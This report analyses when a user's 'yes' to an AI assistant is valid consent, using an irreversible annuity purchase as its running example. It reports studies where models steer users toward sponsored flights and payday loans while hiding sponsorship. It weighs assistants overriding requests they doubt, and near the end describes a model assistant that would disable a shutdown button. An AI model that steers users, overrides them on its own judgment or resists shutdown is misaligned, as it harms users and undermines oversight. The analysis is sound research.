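US law doesn't currently impose such a duty. It treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the software can't owe anyone loyalty. The companies probably don't owe it either, because the ordinary law of agency requires the person giving instructions to have direct control over whoever carries them out. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to create the duty, starting with health care and finance. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority a user has delegated to it, and only to the delegated task.

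They don't think disclosure is enough. It works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to choose, and a user may never see the options an agent passed over. The sponsored-book experiment, in which a warning and labels made no significant difference, supports this view.

The requirement of explicit consent has a similar weakness, because the retired person's "yes, do that" would satisfy it. The ban on steering would offer more protection, at least where the assistant's owner earned a commission. But none of the four obligations clearly covers an assistant that has no commercial tie to any insurer and overrates guaranteed income. Regulation Best Interest handles that case better because it requires brokers to take care over their recommendations as well as put the customer's interests first.

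Congress has so far produced only a draft, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026. It would require providers of agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and would prohibit agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects when Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a voluntary approach, in which an organisation would pair the software with a trusted body whose governing rules put consumers first, and would design the agent to resist hidden kickbacks.

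Existing European law may partly address this problem. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, notes that mistake, fraud and duress can already invalidate consent, and that a mistake might come from an assistant's faulty recommendation. Rida also ranks agents by how much they do alone. At the lowest level, which Rida treats as ordinary online contracting, the agent prepares everything and the user explicitly agrees. The annuity purchase belongs at that level, even though the assistant may have had nearly all the real authority. However, Rida expects courts to examine how the tool and its recommendations produced the decision.

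### Where the comparison breaks down

A broker who cheats clients can lose their licence. In *Mihara*, the jury ordered the broker, Gracis, to pay $2,000 in punitive damages and his firm to pay $66,666. An AI assistant has no licence to lose. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that it also has no assets to pay a judgment, which is one reason they would place the duty on companies. A company can correct every copy of an assistant by retraining the model, whereas punishing Gracis did not improve other brokers. But fear for a career may restrain a human adviser during a conversation, and an assistant will have no similar restraint unless its developer trains it to have one.

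Scale changes what supervisors need to look for. Dean Witter's computer was supposed to flag any account with 15 or more trades or at least $1,000 of commissions in a month. It flagged Mihara's account in April and May of 1971 but missed the 33 transactions in March. This kind of check can catch a broker who harms one client many times, but an assistant that sells a million people one unsuitable annuity each would never set it off. Someone would have to compare recommendations across users, which a company with all the logs could do far more easily than any customer. Lawsuits may not help much, because users typically can't see that an agent has steered them and often lose too little to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. The medical solution would also be expensive at this scale. A hospital can provide an advocate for each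 living donor, but nobody could provide a human advocate for every purchase that an assistant proposes.

The conflict also has a different origin. Gracis knew he earned commissions, so he could have told Mihara about them. An assistant's bias may come from its training, for example because users gave higher ratings to confident recommendations. The assistant may be unable to report such a bias, and its developer may not have noticed it. Regulation Best Interest covers interests that influence a broker "consciously or unconsciously", but only if they belong to a firm or a person.

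The same regulation requires firms to eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period. The closest equivalent for an assistant would be to stop rewarding it for completed purchases during training. Only the developer can do that, and the developer may earn money from the purchases.

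## Conditions for valid consent when one system advises and acts

Developers can give an assistant's users some of the protections that professionals' clients have by building them into the assistant or the software around it. The eight conditions examined here come from medicine, financial regulation, computer security and experiments on AI assistants. Each guards against a different way consent can be invalid, and several work only if another is also met.

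### Disclosing the assistant's interest and its part in the request

US securities law requires advisers to tell clients about a conflict of interest before trading with them. Genasci Smith and colleagues would extend a similar duty to companies that provide AI agents. An assistant could also disclose its part in forming the request, for example by saying, "You asked me about fees, and I suggested the annuity." Software can check both disclosures, because the company knows which products earn it a commission and the log records who mentioned annuities first.

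Assistants often don't volunteer this information. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models as booking assistants on a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two were older OpenAI models. In one test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When the models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, they failed to make the sponsorship clear about 70% of the time. That figure depends on which model judges the replies, though. GPT-4o found hidden sponsorship in 33% of all the open-weight models' replies, while another model found it in 5% of the same replies.

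Disclosure has a weak effect, since labels and a warning made no significant difference in the sponsored-book experiment. Stating the size of the commission might not help much either. When Maier and colleagues raised the commission from 1% to 20%, the rate at which GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight changed by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by about 80 points. A user who knew the commission would have learned almost nothing about how far the advice favoured the sponsor.

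Disclosure also can't cover a bias that nobody has noticed. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because a regulator or a second adviser can use information that most customers ignore.

### Stating aims before hearing a recommendation

Like Armstrong's valet, an assistant could ask what the person wants to achieve and store the answer before recommending anything. Suppose the retired person writes that they want to help a daughter with a deposit, and half an hour later asks for an annuity that takes most of their money. Software could show them both statements before the purchase so they would see that they had changed their mind, though they may have a good reason for doing so.

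A user who states a clear aim can leave an assistant little room to steer the decision. In their main test, Maier and colleagues had a user ask for help getting to Mumbai and offered the models two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. These rates fell to 2.4% and 6.5% when the user also told the models to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not to discuss sponsorship.

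This works less well for someone with only a vague worry, whose answer may depend on how the question is worded. "How worried are you about running out of money?" invites a different answer from "What would you like to do with your savings?" A question that the assistant can't reword would reduce this problem.

Assistants may also push back against the aims people give them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that help people control their own lives. In one test, 500 simulated users each stated an unusual value and faced a choice where following it had a downside. One, for example, would buy only hexagonal furniture, but the hexagonal set cost $18,700 and required a loan, while an ordinary set cost $8,500. Each reply started with 10 points and lost 5 for pressing the user to drop the value, 4 for telling them to act against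 it, and 3 each for moral judgments and for subtler steering.

The average score was 42%, but a low score isn't always a bad sign, because the benchmark counts unrequested counterarguments as steering. A model could lose points for saying that a loan is a lot to take on for hexagons, which many people would want to hear. In the annuity case, too, an assistant should be able to question the person's aim, as long as it doesn't replace that aim without saying so.

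### Showing the alternatives side by side

Patients should hear about reasonable alternatives and what will happen without treatment. An assistant recommending the annuity should likewise show a smaller annuity, gradual withdrawals and leaving the savings alone. It should also present each option in more than one framing, so that the person reads both "a guaranteed income for life" and "money you can never take out again". Chwang objects that two framings in a fixed order can act as a new frame. But a table with the same rows for every option would at least prevent the assistant from describing the annuity at length and the alternatives in a few flat words. Software can easily check for empty cells, but not whether someone chose the rows to favour one option.

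Maier and colleagues tested a request of this kind, in which the user asked the model to list the flights in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The most resistant model, IBM's granite-4.0-micro, still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time.

The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the request also included an instruction to choose by price. A similar instruction without a table had already removed nearly all the sponsored recommendations, and no version of the test asked for a table without saying how to choose. So the table itself may have added little. It would probably matter more to a person than to a model, because a person can read the table and ignore the recommendation, but the experiment had no human participants. Annuities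 are also harder to compare than flights, because no single row determines the best choice the way price did for flights.

The models did far worse when the sponsored product was harmful. In another test, the user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small, expensive, short-term loans. The open-weight models promoted these loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues didn't try the table here. They argue that someone in distress isn't in a position to shop around, so only safety training would help. A table comparing three payday lenders would indeed be of little use without a column for not borrowing, which is the main reason to include doing nothing among the options.

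### Leaving value judgments to the person

Even a complete and accurate table doesn't show how much a retired person should value security compared with freedom. An assistant that recommends an annuity has to assume an answer, and the person may not notice the assumption.

In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested how models handle a similar judgment when two people must choose together. Each person rated five options. In one case, one person gave option C a 1 and the other gave it a 9, while both gave option D a 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D doesn't leave anyone very unhappy, so which is better depends on what one considers fair.

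Du gave 1,200 conflicts of this type to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. When the user didn't say who should settle the question, the models picked an option 93% to 98% of the time. When the user said that the model shouldn't decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, GPT picked an option once and the others never did. Instead, they explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose an approach. Du calls this "structured deferral". The models still gave advice under the same instruction when both people had the same favourite, recommending an option in 83% to 100% of those cases.

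So these models can lay out a value judgment and leave it to the user, but they rarely do so unless told to. A retired couple who disagree about whether to lock up their savings would be in much the same position as Du's pairs. Du didn't test advice to individuals, who have to weigh their own conflicting wishes and seldom have numerical ratings for them. A developer could give an assistant savings questions that depend on values and count how often it settles them unasked.

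People may also want the assistant to decide. When Du's users delegated the judgment, all three models always picked an option, but their choices differed. With one set of ratings, Claude chose the option with the highest total in 53% of cases and Qwen did so in 81%, although both could apply either approach perfectly when told which to use. Someone who says "you decide" has therefore authorised a value judgment without knowing what it will be. An assistant could fix this by stating the judgment before acting on it, such as "I'll put a steady income ahead of access to your money."

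*HumanAgencyBench* also tests models on important decisions. The simulated users beg the model to decide for them, in one case between two cancer treatments, and promise to do whatever it recommends. A reply loses 8 of its 10 points for making the decision or pushing hard for one option, and 4 for subtler steering such as biased framing. It also loses 2 points for not saying that the decision is important and 2 for not saying that it belongs to the user. The average score was 39%, ranging from 60% for Anthropic's models to 18% for xAI's. Models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended something.

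These weights seem wrong for judging consent. Suppose an assistant describes every option in a way that favours the annuity, then tells the user that the decision is important and entirely theirs. It loses 4 points and can still score 6. An assistant that describes the options fairly but openly urges the user to choose the annuity loses 8. The user can see an open recommendation and discount it, whereas people in persuasion experiments mostly failed to notice biased descriptions. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

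### Consulting a second adviser

Hospitals give living organ donors an advocate who doesn't depend on the transplant going ahead. A retired person could similarly show the annuity contract to a second assistant from another company. This protects them only if the second assistant makes different mistakes. Suppose each assistant is wrong about 10 annuities in every 100. If their errors are independent, the second repeats on average 1 of the first one's 10 mistakes and catches the other 9. If similar training has given them similar biases, the second might repeat 6 of the 10, and in those 6 cases its agreement would make the person more confident in bad advice.

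A developer or regulator can measure how many of the first adviser's mistakes the second repeats by giving both advisers problems with known answers, such as the choice between investment providers in Greubel's experiment. The second adviser's overall accuracy doesn't show how many mistakes the two share.

Using an adviser with different training isn't enough if its incentives are the same. The twelve models in the flight study came from six developers, and each recommended the sponsored flight at least 17% of the time. Eleven of the twelve promoted payday lenders in at least 93% of replies. All twelve had instructions that favoured a sponsor, and most followed those instructions. An adviser without a sponsor would have avoided that problem, but it could still share a bias from training. If users everywhere give higher ratings to confident, reassuring answers, assistants from competing companies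 could all learn to oversell guaranteed income.

Disagreement between advisers is more informative than agreement. Du's three models often chose different options for the same pair of people, which would have shown anyone who consulted two of them that the answer depended on a value judgment. When two models agree, they may both be right or share a bias, and the user cannot tell which.

### Who writes what the person approves

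An agent that writes its own approval requests controls what the person believes they are approving. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a property called Consent Integrity to prevent this. A trusted component outside the agent must describe the action, based on the action itself and not the agent's account of it. The description must include safety-relevant facts, such as whether the action permanently destroys something. The agent must be unable to alter or answer the approval screen, and the approval must cover only that exact action.

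The idea comes from digital signatures, where the document someone sees on the screen should match the one they sign. Hardware wallets, small devices that authorise payments in digital currency, use the same principle. They show the payment on their own screens in case someone has tampered with the computer.

Weng built a prototype for programming agents. It describes commands and ties each approval to a single command, but it relies on other software to keep the agent from bypassing the check or tampering with the screen. On a public catalogue of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary tools, it flagged 90% and let 10% through as harmless. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it asked for approval 96% of the time, mostly because it couldn't determine what a command would do. Trusting more tools would reduce the number of prompts but let more misuse through, and Weng argues that a component that only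 inspects commands as they arrive can't avoid this trade-off. People asked to approve 96% of commands would also quickly start approving out of habit.

An annuity purchase is much easier to describe than a computer command, because the order has an amount, a recipient and a set of contract terms. The bank or insurer could produce the approval screen directly from the order. An auditor could check a sample of screens against the completed purchases.

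ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's assistant both find products and pay for them, partly meets the conditions for valid consent. According to OpenAI's November release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), users review the merchant, items, total and card before each payment and approve it with their face or fingerprint. Those details would show a retired person buying an annuity its price and seller, but not that the purchase was permanent or that the assistant had suggested it.

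Weng's property guarantees that the description is accurate but not that the person understands it, and Weng didn't test whether people did. Like a confirmation question, the property can't help someone the assistant has already persuaded.

### Adding up the steps

As Mihara's case showed, a person can approve every step without noticing what the steps add up to. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger for this kind of problem. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

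The ledger shows the user's original restriction verbatim, along with the exact file and recipient. It also shows, in a single statement, that the file came from raw invoice data and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. This statement links to the recorded steps behind it so that the user can check them. A separate program tracks where each file came from and never relies on the agent's account.

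To test the design, the researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| Approval screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
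| Details, original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of organising those facts around their consequence. After adjusting for the type of task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced approvals of forbidden requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may not have helped. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each screen. This is worrying because these violations are the hardest to work out from a log.

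Even with the ledger, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, in a study where half the requests were forbidden. They might well do worse in ordinary use, where violations are rare and people stop looking for them. The tracking program worked better when it could block actions itself. Out of 120 runs, those in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100.

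A savings ledger might display the message "After this transfer, you will be unable to withdraw £62,000 of your £90,000." That would help someone whose assistant moved the money in fifty small steps. But the program can report a violation only if the person has set a restriction, such as always keeping £40,000 within reach, so this condition depends partly on people stating their aims first. The ledger also records only an agent's actions, so a version for advisers would need to show which steps the assistant had proposed.

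### Time to reconsider and a way to undo

Like a patient before an operation, a person buying an annuity should be able to change their mind after saying yes. The assistant could wait before paying, and the seller could allow cancellation for some time afterwards. Both are easy to check, since a tester can look up the length of the wait in a log and try to cancel.

A pause should weaken the effect of a default, because defaults had little or no advantage in experiments where people took longer to decide. The effect of persuasion may last longer. If it faded as slowly as the effect of the social media conversations that Velez and colleagues studied, about 60% of it would remain after three weeks. The main benefit of waiting may be the chance to talk to someone else. The assistant would also have to avoid the subject during the wait, because a daily remark about outliving one's savings, for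 example, could renew the effect.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most let users change their permissions, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had no way to withdraw its access to a folder during a session, and ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Companies update these products often, so the details may have changed.

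Revoking permission only prevents future actions. Getting money back from an annuity depends on the insurer, and the person also has to discover the mistake while they can still cancel. Someone who wrongly believes they can withdraw money in an emergency may not find out until an emergency happens, perhaps ten years later.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish rules for how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) commits not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit instead of revenue. OpenAI updated the rules in August 2026, but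 none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns manipulation.

The Model Spec also ranks instructions by who sent them. A user's messages have authority and the assistant's own earlier messages have none, so an assistant that recommends an annuity can't treat its recommendation as an instruction to buy one. But once the user replies "yes, do that", the recommendation has the user's authority, even though the idea came from the assistant.

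Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This standard is stricter than disclosing a commission because it covers methods as well as interests. But it would not catch an assistant that sincerely overrates guaranteed income, because that assistant would be comfortable disclosing everything it had said.

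Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules. It makes an exception where errors would have severe consequences or where there is reason to doubt the model's judgment. An irreversible purchase that the assistant recommended seems to meet both criteria, because the assistant would have to judge whether its own influence was fair. So Anthropic's reasoning supports a firm rule for such purchases.

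Written instructions don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In the flight study, an instruction to act only in the customer's interest reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. When the user asked for a table and the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations fell to zero. Training a model on a rule may work better than adding it to a prompt. But rules for a model can at best secure the conditions that depend on what the model does, such as disclosure and fair descriptions. An independent adviser, a trustworthy approval screen and a right to cancel have to come from outside the model.

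### Which conditions the annuity needs

The annuity in the running example is permanent, takes most of a person's savings and was the assistant's idea, so the buyer needs more protection than with almost any other purchase. The table gives a judgment on each condition, based on the evidence above and the ordinary requirements of informed consent.

| Condition | Does the annuity need it? | What could replace it |
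|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes, if anyone earns money from the sale | Nothing, but it can't replace the other conditions either |
| Aims stated first | Yes, unless an independent adviser takes part | A second adviser who asks about aims afresh |
| Alternatives, including doing nothing | Yes | A second adviser who explains them |
| Value judgments left to the person | Yes | Delegation, if the person knows which judgment the assistant will make |
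| Second adviser | Yes, if the person began with only a vague worry | A clear aim from before the conversation, or a long right to cancel |
| Separate approval screen | Yes | Nothing |
| Combined effect of several steps | Only if the assistant buys in stages | A fixed limit on the total |
| Time to reconsider and a way to undo | A delay, since this annuity allows no cancellation | Nothing, unless the person had already decided before the conversation |

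The separate screen and the list of alternatives are essential because, without them, the person may not know what they are agreeing to or what else they could do. But they don't protect someone whose wish for an annuity came from a one-sided conversation. That person needs something the conversation couldn't have influenced, such as an aim they wrote down beforehand or an adviser who wasn't part of it. If the assistant created the wish, there is no earlier aim to rely on, so the outside adviser matters most.

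Suppose the retired person first writes that they want to stop worrying about bills but might help a grandson through university. The assistant shows them a full annuity, a half-sized one, gradual withdrawals and no change, and lists for each the monthly income, the money available in an emergency and what the family would inherit. It mentions that the insurer pays the assistant's owner a commission. A week later, an adviser with no stake in the sale reads the contract with them, and they choose the half-sized annuity. The insurer then shows them the price on its own screen and tells them they can never get the money back. Their consent would be sound, even though they never thought of an annuity until the assistant suggested one.

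An assistant can suggest something and do it as soon as the person says yes if a mistake would be minor, easy to notice and easy to reverse, and would affect nobody else. It should still be truthful, but it doesn't need to meet any of the eight conditions to choose a recipe, move a reminder or reorder washing powder. A weekly spending limit would keep small purchases from adding up to too much. Price alone is a poor way to identify low-stakes tasks, though. A £200 payday loan may cost less than a month's groceries, but it could have serious consequences for someone who can't repay it.

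## What the assistant should do when consent is in doubt

A retired person may say "yes, do that" to an annuity long before their agreement meets the conditions for valid consent. The assistant could buy the annuity anyway. It could also decline, which leaves the savings where they are, though the person can still call the insurer. As a middle course, it could do only the easily reversed steps, such as getting quotes and filling in forms. It could also refer the person to an adviser with no stake in the sale, or wait a week without mentioning annuities.

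Philosophers have long defended a short delay of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to cross a damaged bridge who can't understand a warning. A soft paternalist would hold them back only long enough to find out whether they know about the damage, and would let them cross if they do. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes a similar rule from Joel Feinberg, under which the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or if it takes a temporary intervention to find out. A week's wait or a second opinion fits that rule, but a permanent refusal fits it only if the assistant already knows that the request wasn't voluntary.

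Doing only the reversible part of a task works if that part is in fact reversible. Anthropic wants its model Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline it rather than stop partway through. An assistant that sold someone's investments to buy an annuity, then had doubts and stopped before buying it, could leave them with a tax bill and no income.

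### When a check is worth its cost

An invented example shows how to choose between buying, checking and declining. Suppose a wanted annuity is worth 10 to the person and an unwanted one costs them 30. An independent check costs 1, stops 80% of unwanted purchases and blocks no wanted ones. Let p be the probability that the request is the person's own, meaning that they would still make it after a fair account of the options. The expected values are:

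- Buy at once: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30
- Check first: 10p − 0.2 × 30(1 − p) − 1 = 16p − 7
- Decline: 0

Buying is better than checking when 40p − 30 > 16p − 7, which means p is above 23/24, or about 0.96. Checking is better than declining when 16p − 7 > 0, which means p is above 7/16, or about 0.44. Below 7/16, declining is best.

| Probability that the request is the person's own | Buy at once | Check first | Decline |
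|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −18 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 60% | −6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 6 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 8.8 | 0 |

Doctors face the same problem when they suspect a disease and must choose whether to treat, test or do nothing. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that a doctor with no test available should treat if the probability of disease is above harm / (harm + benefit). Harm is what treatment does to a healthy patient, and benefit is what it does for a sick one. For the annuity, the threshold is 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. When a test is available, there are two thresholds instead, one below this value and one above it.

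The thresholds depend heavily on the stakes. If the person could cancel the annuity and a mistake meant a loss of only 2, the assistant should buy at once whenever p was above about 0.38. The thresholds also depend on the quality of the check. Suppose the only check is a confirmation question that carries a loss of 0.1 and stops 10% of unwanted purchases. Asking it would be best only when p was between about 0.73 and 0.97, so at p = 0.6 the assistant should decline.

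Developers shouldn't set these thresholds by instinct. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, most doctors said they wouldn't treat suspected tuberculosis unless its probability was at least 20% to 50%, although calculations put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. Calculations based on health workers' own estimates of the risks also gave low thresholds, so the gap seems to have arisen when they combined those estimates into a decision. They may have minded causing a death more than failing to prevent one. A developer could easily make a similar mistake, because newspapers may report on someone ruined by an annuity, while few people will hear about a retiree who never got the income they wanted.

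### Who estimates the probability

The assistant would naturally supply the value of p that the calculation needs, but it would then be judging its own influence. If p is really 0.5 and an assistant trained to sell estimates it at 0.97, the assistant buys the annuity and the person loses 10 on average, whereas checking first would have gained them 1. If p is really 0.9 and an assistant that disapproves of annuities estimates it at 0.4, the assistant declines and the person misses out on 7.4.

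The second error is more troubling for anyone who wants people to stay in control. Doubts about consent were supposed to limit the assistant's influence, but the assistant can use them to discount any request it dislikes. If someone rejects its advice and asks to keep their savings in cash, it could tell them that they don't really mean it.

This problem is part of a wider debate about whether AI systems should obey unconditionally. An assistant that obeys every request has a reason to influence what people request. In theory, refusing requests it has improperly shaped would remove that reason. But this works only if the assistant judges its own influence honestly, and an assistant that honest would be unlikely to manipulate people in the first place.

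OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case, and cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons. Anthropic takes a position between obedience and independence. Claude may refuse to take part in something, like a conscientious objector, if it does so openly. But it shouldn't use lies or sabotage to prevent an appropriate person from stopping it.

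The case for disobedience is clearest when the system has information that the person has missed. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives examples such as an inventory robot that takes another route to avoid a restricted safety zone. Anyone can check afterwards whether the zone was restricted, but checking whether a request for an annuity was the person's own is much harder. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models the tension between a human leader and an AI follower, also notes that the follower needs a good model of what the human intends and knows.

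### What a disobedient robot needs to know

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot does better by disobeying a person. In the model, the person gives a series of orders, and the robot infers their preferences from the orders so far and takes the action that best fits its estimate. Obeying is best if the person always gives the best order, but if they sometimes make mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of them does better by occasionally disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also learns their preferences more slowly.

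The results change when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a savings assistant scores every plan as a weighted sum of guaranteed income and access to money. A full annuity scores 1 and 0, no annuity scores 0 and 1, and a half-sized annuity scores 0.5 and 0.5. Whatever the weights, one of the extremes scores at least as well as the half-sized annuity. So when someone asks for the half-sized one, the assistant concludes that they have made a mistake, unless the weights are equal. The person may have a good reason that the model omits, such as not wanting to stake everything on a guess about how long they will live.

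In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out relevant considerations disobeyed too much and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed too much but still did better than one that always obeyed. A developer who isn't sure what retired people care about should therefore err on the side of including more considerations in the model.

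They also devised a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing something. The robot assumes whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely, so it will follow a first order if any preferences in its model would make that order best. During a trial period, it obeys every order but records whether it would have followed each one had it been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot using this check did better than the original when its model was missing considerations, and just as well when it wasn't.

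But the model assumes that people have fixed preferences and make random errors, and that the robot has no influence on their orders. The test would fail if an assistant shaped people's requests. Requests from people it had talked into annuities would fit its model of their preferences, so the trial period would reveal nothing wrong. The assistant would be inclined to override requests that didn't fit its model, and those would more often be ones it hadn't shaped.

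This suggests that an assistant should doubt requests that match its own advice and obey those that go against it, unless there is another reason to refuse, such as harm to someone else. The assistant could then no longer use doubts about consent to discount requests it dislikes. The rule has a loophole, since an assistant can steer someone without recommending anything, by describing some options warmly and others flatly. To close it, someone would have to compare requests with what the assistant's training rewards as well as with what it openly advised.

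For now, Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience. Carey and Everitt also warn that if a robot that infers what people want starts with inaccurate assumptions about someone's values, it may ignore that person's instructions, so they can't use instructions to correct the assumptions.

### Taking the estimate away from the assistant

A fixed rule can avoid the need to estimate p. In the worked example, the value of buying at once minus the value of checking first is 24p − 23, so skipping the check gains the person at most 1 and can lose them up to 23. Always checking before large, irreversible purchases therefore sacrifices little, even when the assistant would have judged correctly. Anthropic accepts firm rules where their absence would create incentives for manipulation. An assistant that could skip the check by raising its estimate of p would have such an incentive.

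Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, proposes sorting actions by how reversible they are, how much is at stake, how far they express who the person is, and whether there is time for review. An AI agent could never take some actions by itself, even with the user's consent, including irrevocable financial commitments above a limit the user sets. A retired person buying an annuity above that limit would have to complete the purchase themselves. This protects people well, but it takes help away from anyone who finds forms difficult. Valente acknowledges that agents are most valuable in the same conditions that make them hard to oversee.

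Always checking also works badly when few of the requests are people's own. Suppose again that 60 retired people ask for an annuity after a recommendation and 10 of them already wanted one. If none of the other 50 would have asked after a fair account, checking all 60 requests yields 10 × 10 − 50 × 0.2 × 30 − 60 = −260. Declining them all yields 0 but turns away the 10 who already wanted an annuity. It is better to stop making the recommendation. In the original example, 10 people then ask, 9 of whom want the annuity, and checking them yields 9 × 10 − 1 × 0.2 × 30 − 10 = 74. The developer can measure the recommendation's effect with an experiment, without asking the assistant for its opinion.

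Someone outside the system could judge individual cases using evidence from outside the conversation, such as aims the person wrote down beforehand, but a judge whom the seller pays has a motive to find that the person consented. Valente suggests looking for warning signs across many approvals, including very fast answers, users almost always choosing the same option, and approval rates that hardly vary between kinds of high-stakes action. These signs could reveal what he calls "agency laundering", where the user authorises an action that the agent has effectively decided on, but they can't show whether a particular retiree really consented.

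### Requests to stop or undo

An assistant should treat a request to stop differently from a request to act. Suppose the person says "hold on, don't buy it" while the assistant is preparing the order. If they mean it and the assistant carries on, they lose 30. If they don't mean it and the assistant stops, they lose perhaps 1, because they have to ask again. Stopping is better unless the probability that they mean it is below 1/31, or about 3%. The assistant can therefore obey without estimating that probability, which gives it no chance to argue that the person isn't thinking clearly.

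The rule is safe only if stopping does little harm, a condition that Carey and Everitt call caution. An assistant should arrange a purchase so that the person can stop it at any stage without ending up worse off. If the assistant has already sold their investments, stopping may harm them.

Requests to undo something need slightly more care. Cancelling an order that the insurer hasn't processed restores the person's earlier position, but cashing in a pension to "get back to where I was" may be as irreversible as buying an annuity. The assistant should obey without question only if undoing costs little and the person could change their mind again.

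An assistant can also influence a person's request to stop. If its owner earned fees on the person's savings, the assistant might frighten them out of buying an annuity they wanted. Holtman's simulated agent did something similar when designers set its reward for stopping too high. This usually does less damage than a bad purchase, because the person can buy the annuity later, though perhaps at a worse rate.

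### Empowerment as a fallback

If a person's consent is invalid, the consent override does not apply, and the assistant goes back to protecting their empowerment by leaving the savings alone. Mill similarly argued against letting people sell themselves into slavery, because limiting that choice protects their later autonomy.

But the argument works best when someone is giving up nearly all their future choices, and an annuity usually leaves a person with many. A fallback that blocked every doubtful irreversible choice would block many that people want. In the worked example, if 70% of requests are people's own, declining them all yields an average of 4.2 less per request than checking.

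Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to be less rigid, since it would eventually obey a command. They also suggest a middle course, in which the assistant learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. When the annuity cuts a person's options from eight to two, the loss is 2 bits if all eight count equally. If the assistant learns that the two remaining goals are 90% likely to be the ones that matter, the loss falls to −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and the assistant would hardly resist. That is reasonable if the evidence comes from what the person said before any advice, but not if it comes from a request the assistant shaped, because the assistant's own influence would then have removed the protection.

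Their assistant would also rely on its own predictions about people. It would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it thought they most probably wouldn't use them that way. It wouldn't always respect requests to stop. Heitzig and Potham prove that in most versions of a simple model, it would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would be less willing to accept a pause if people lost a lot of power without it. A retired person who had come to depend on such an assistant would therefore find it harder to switch off.

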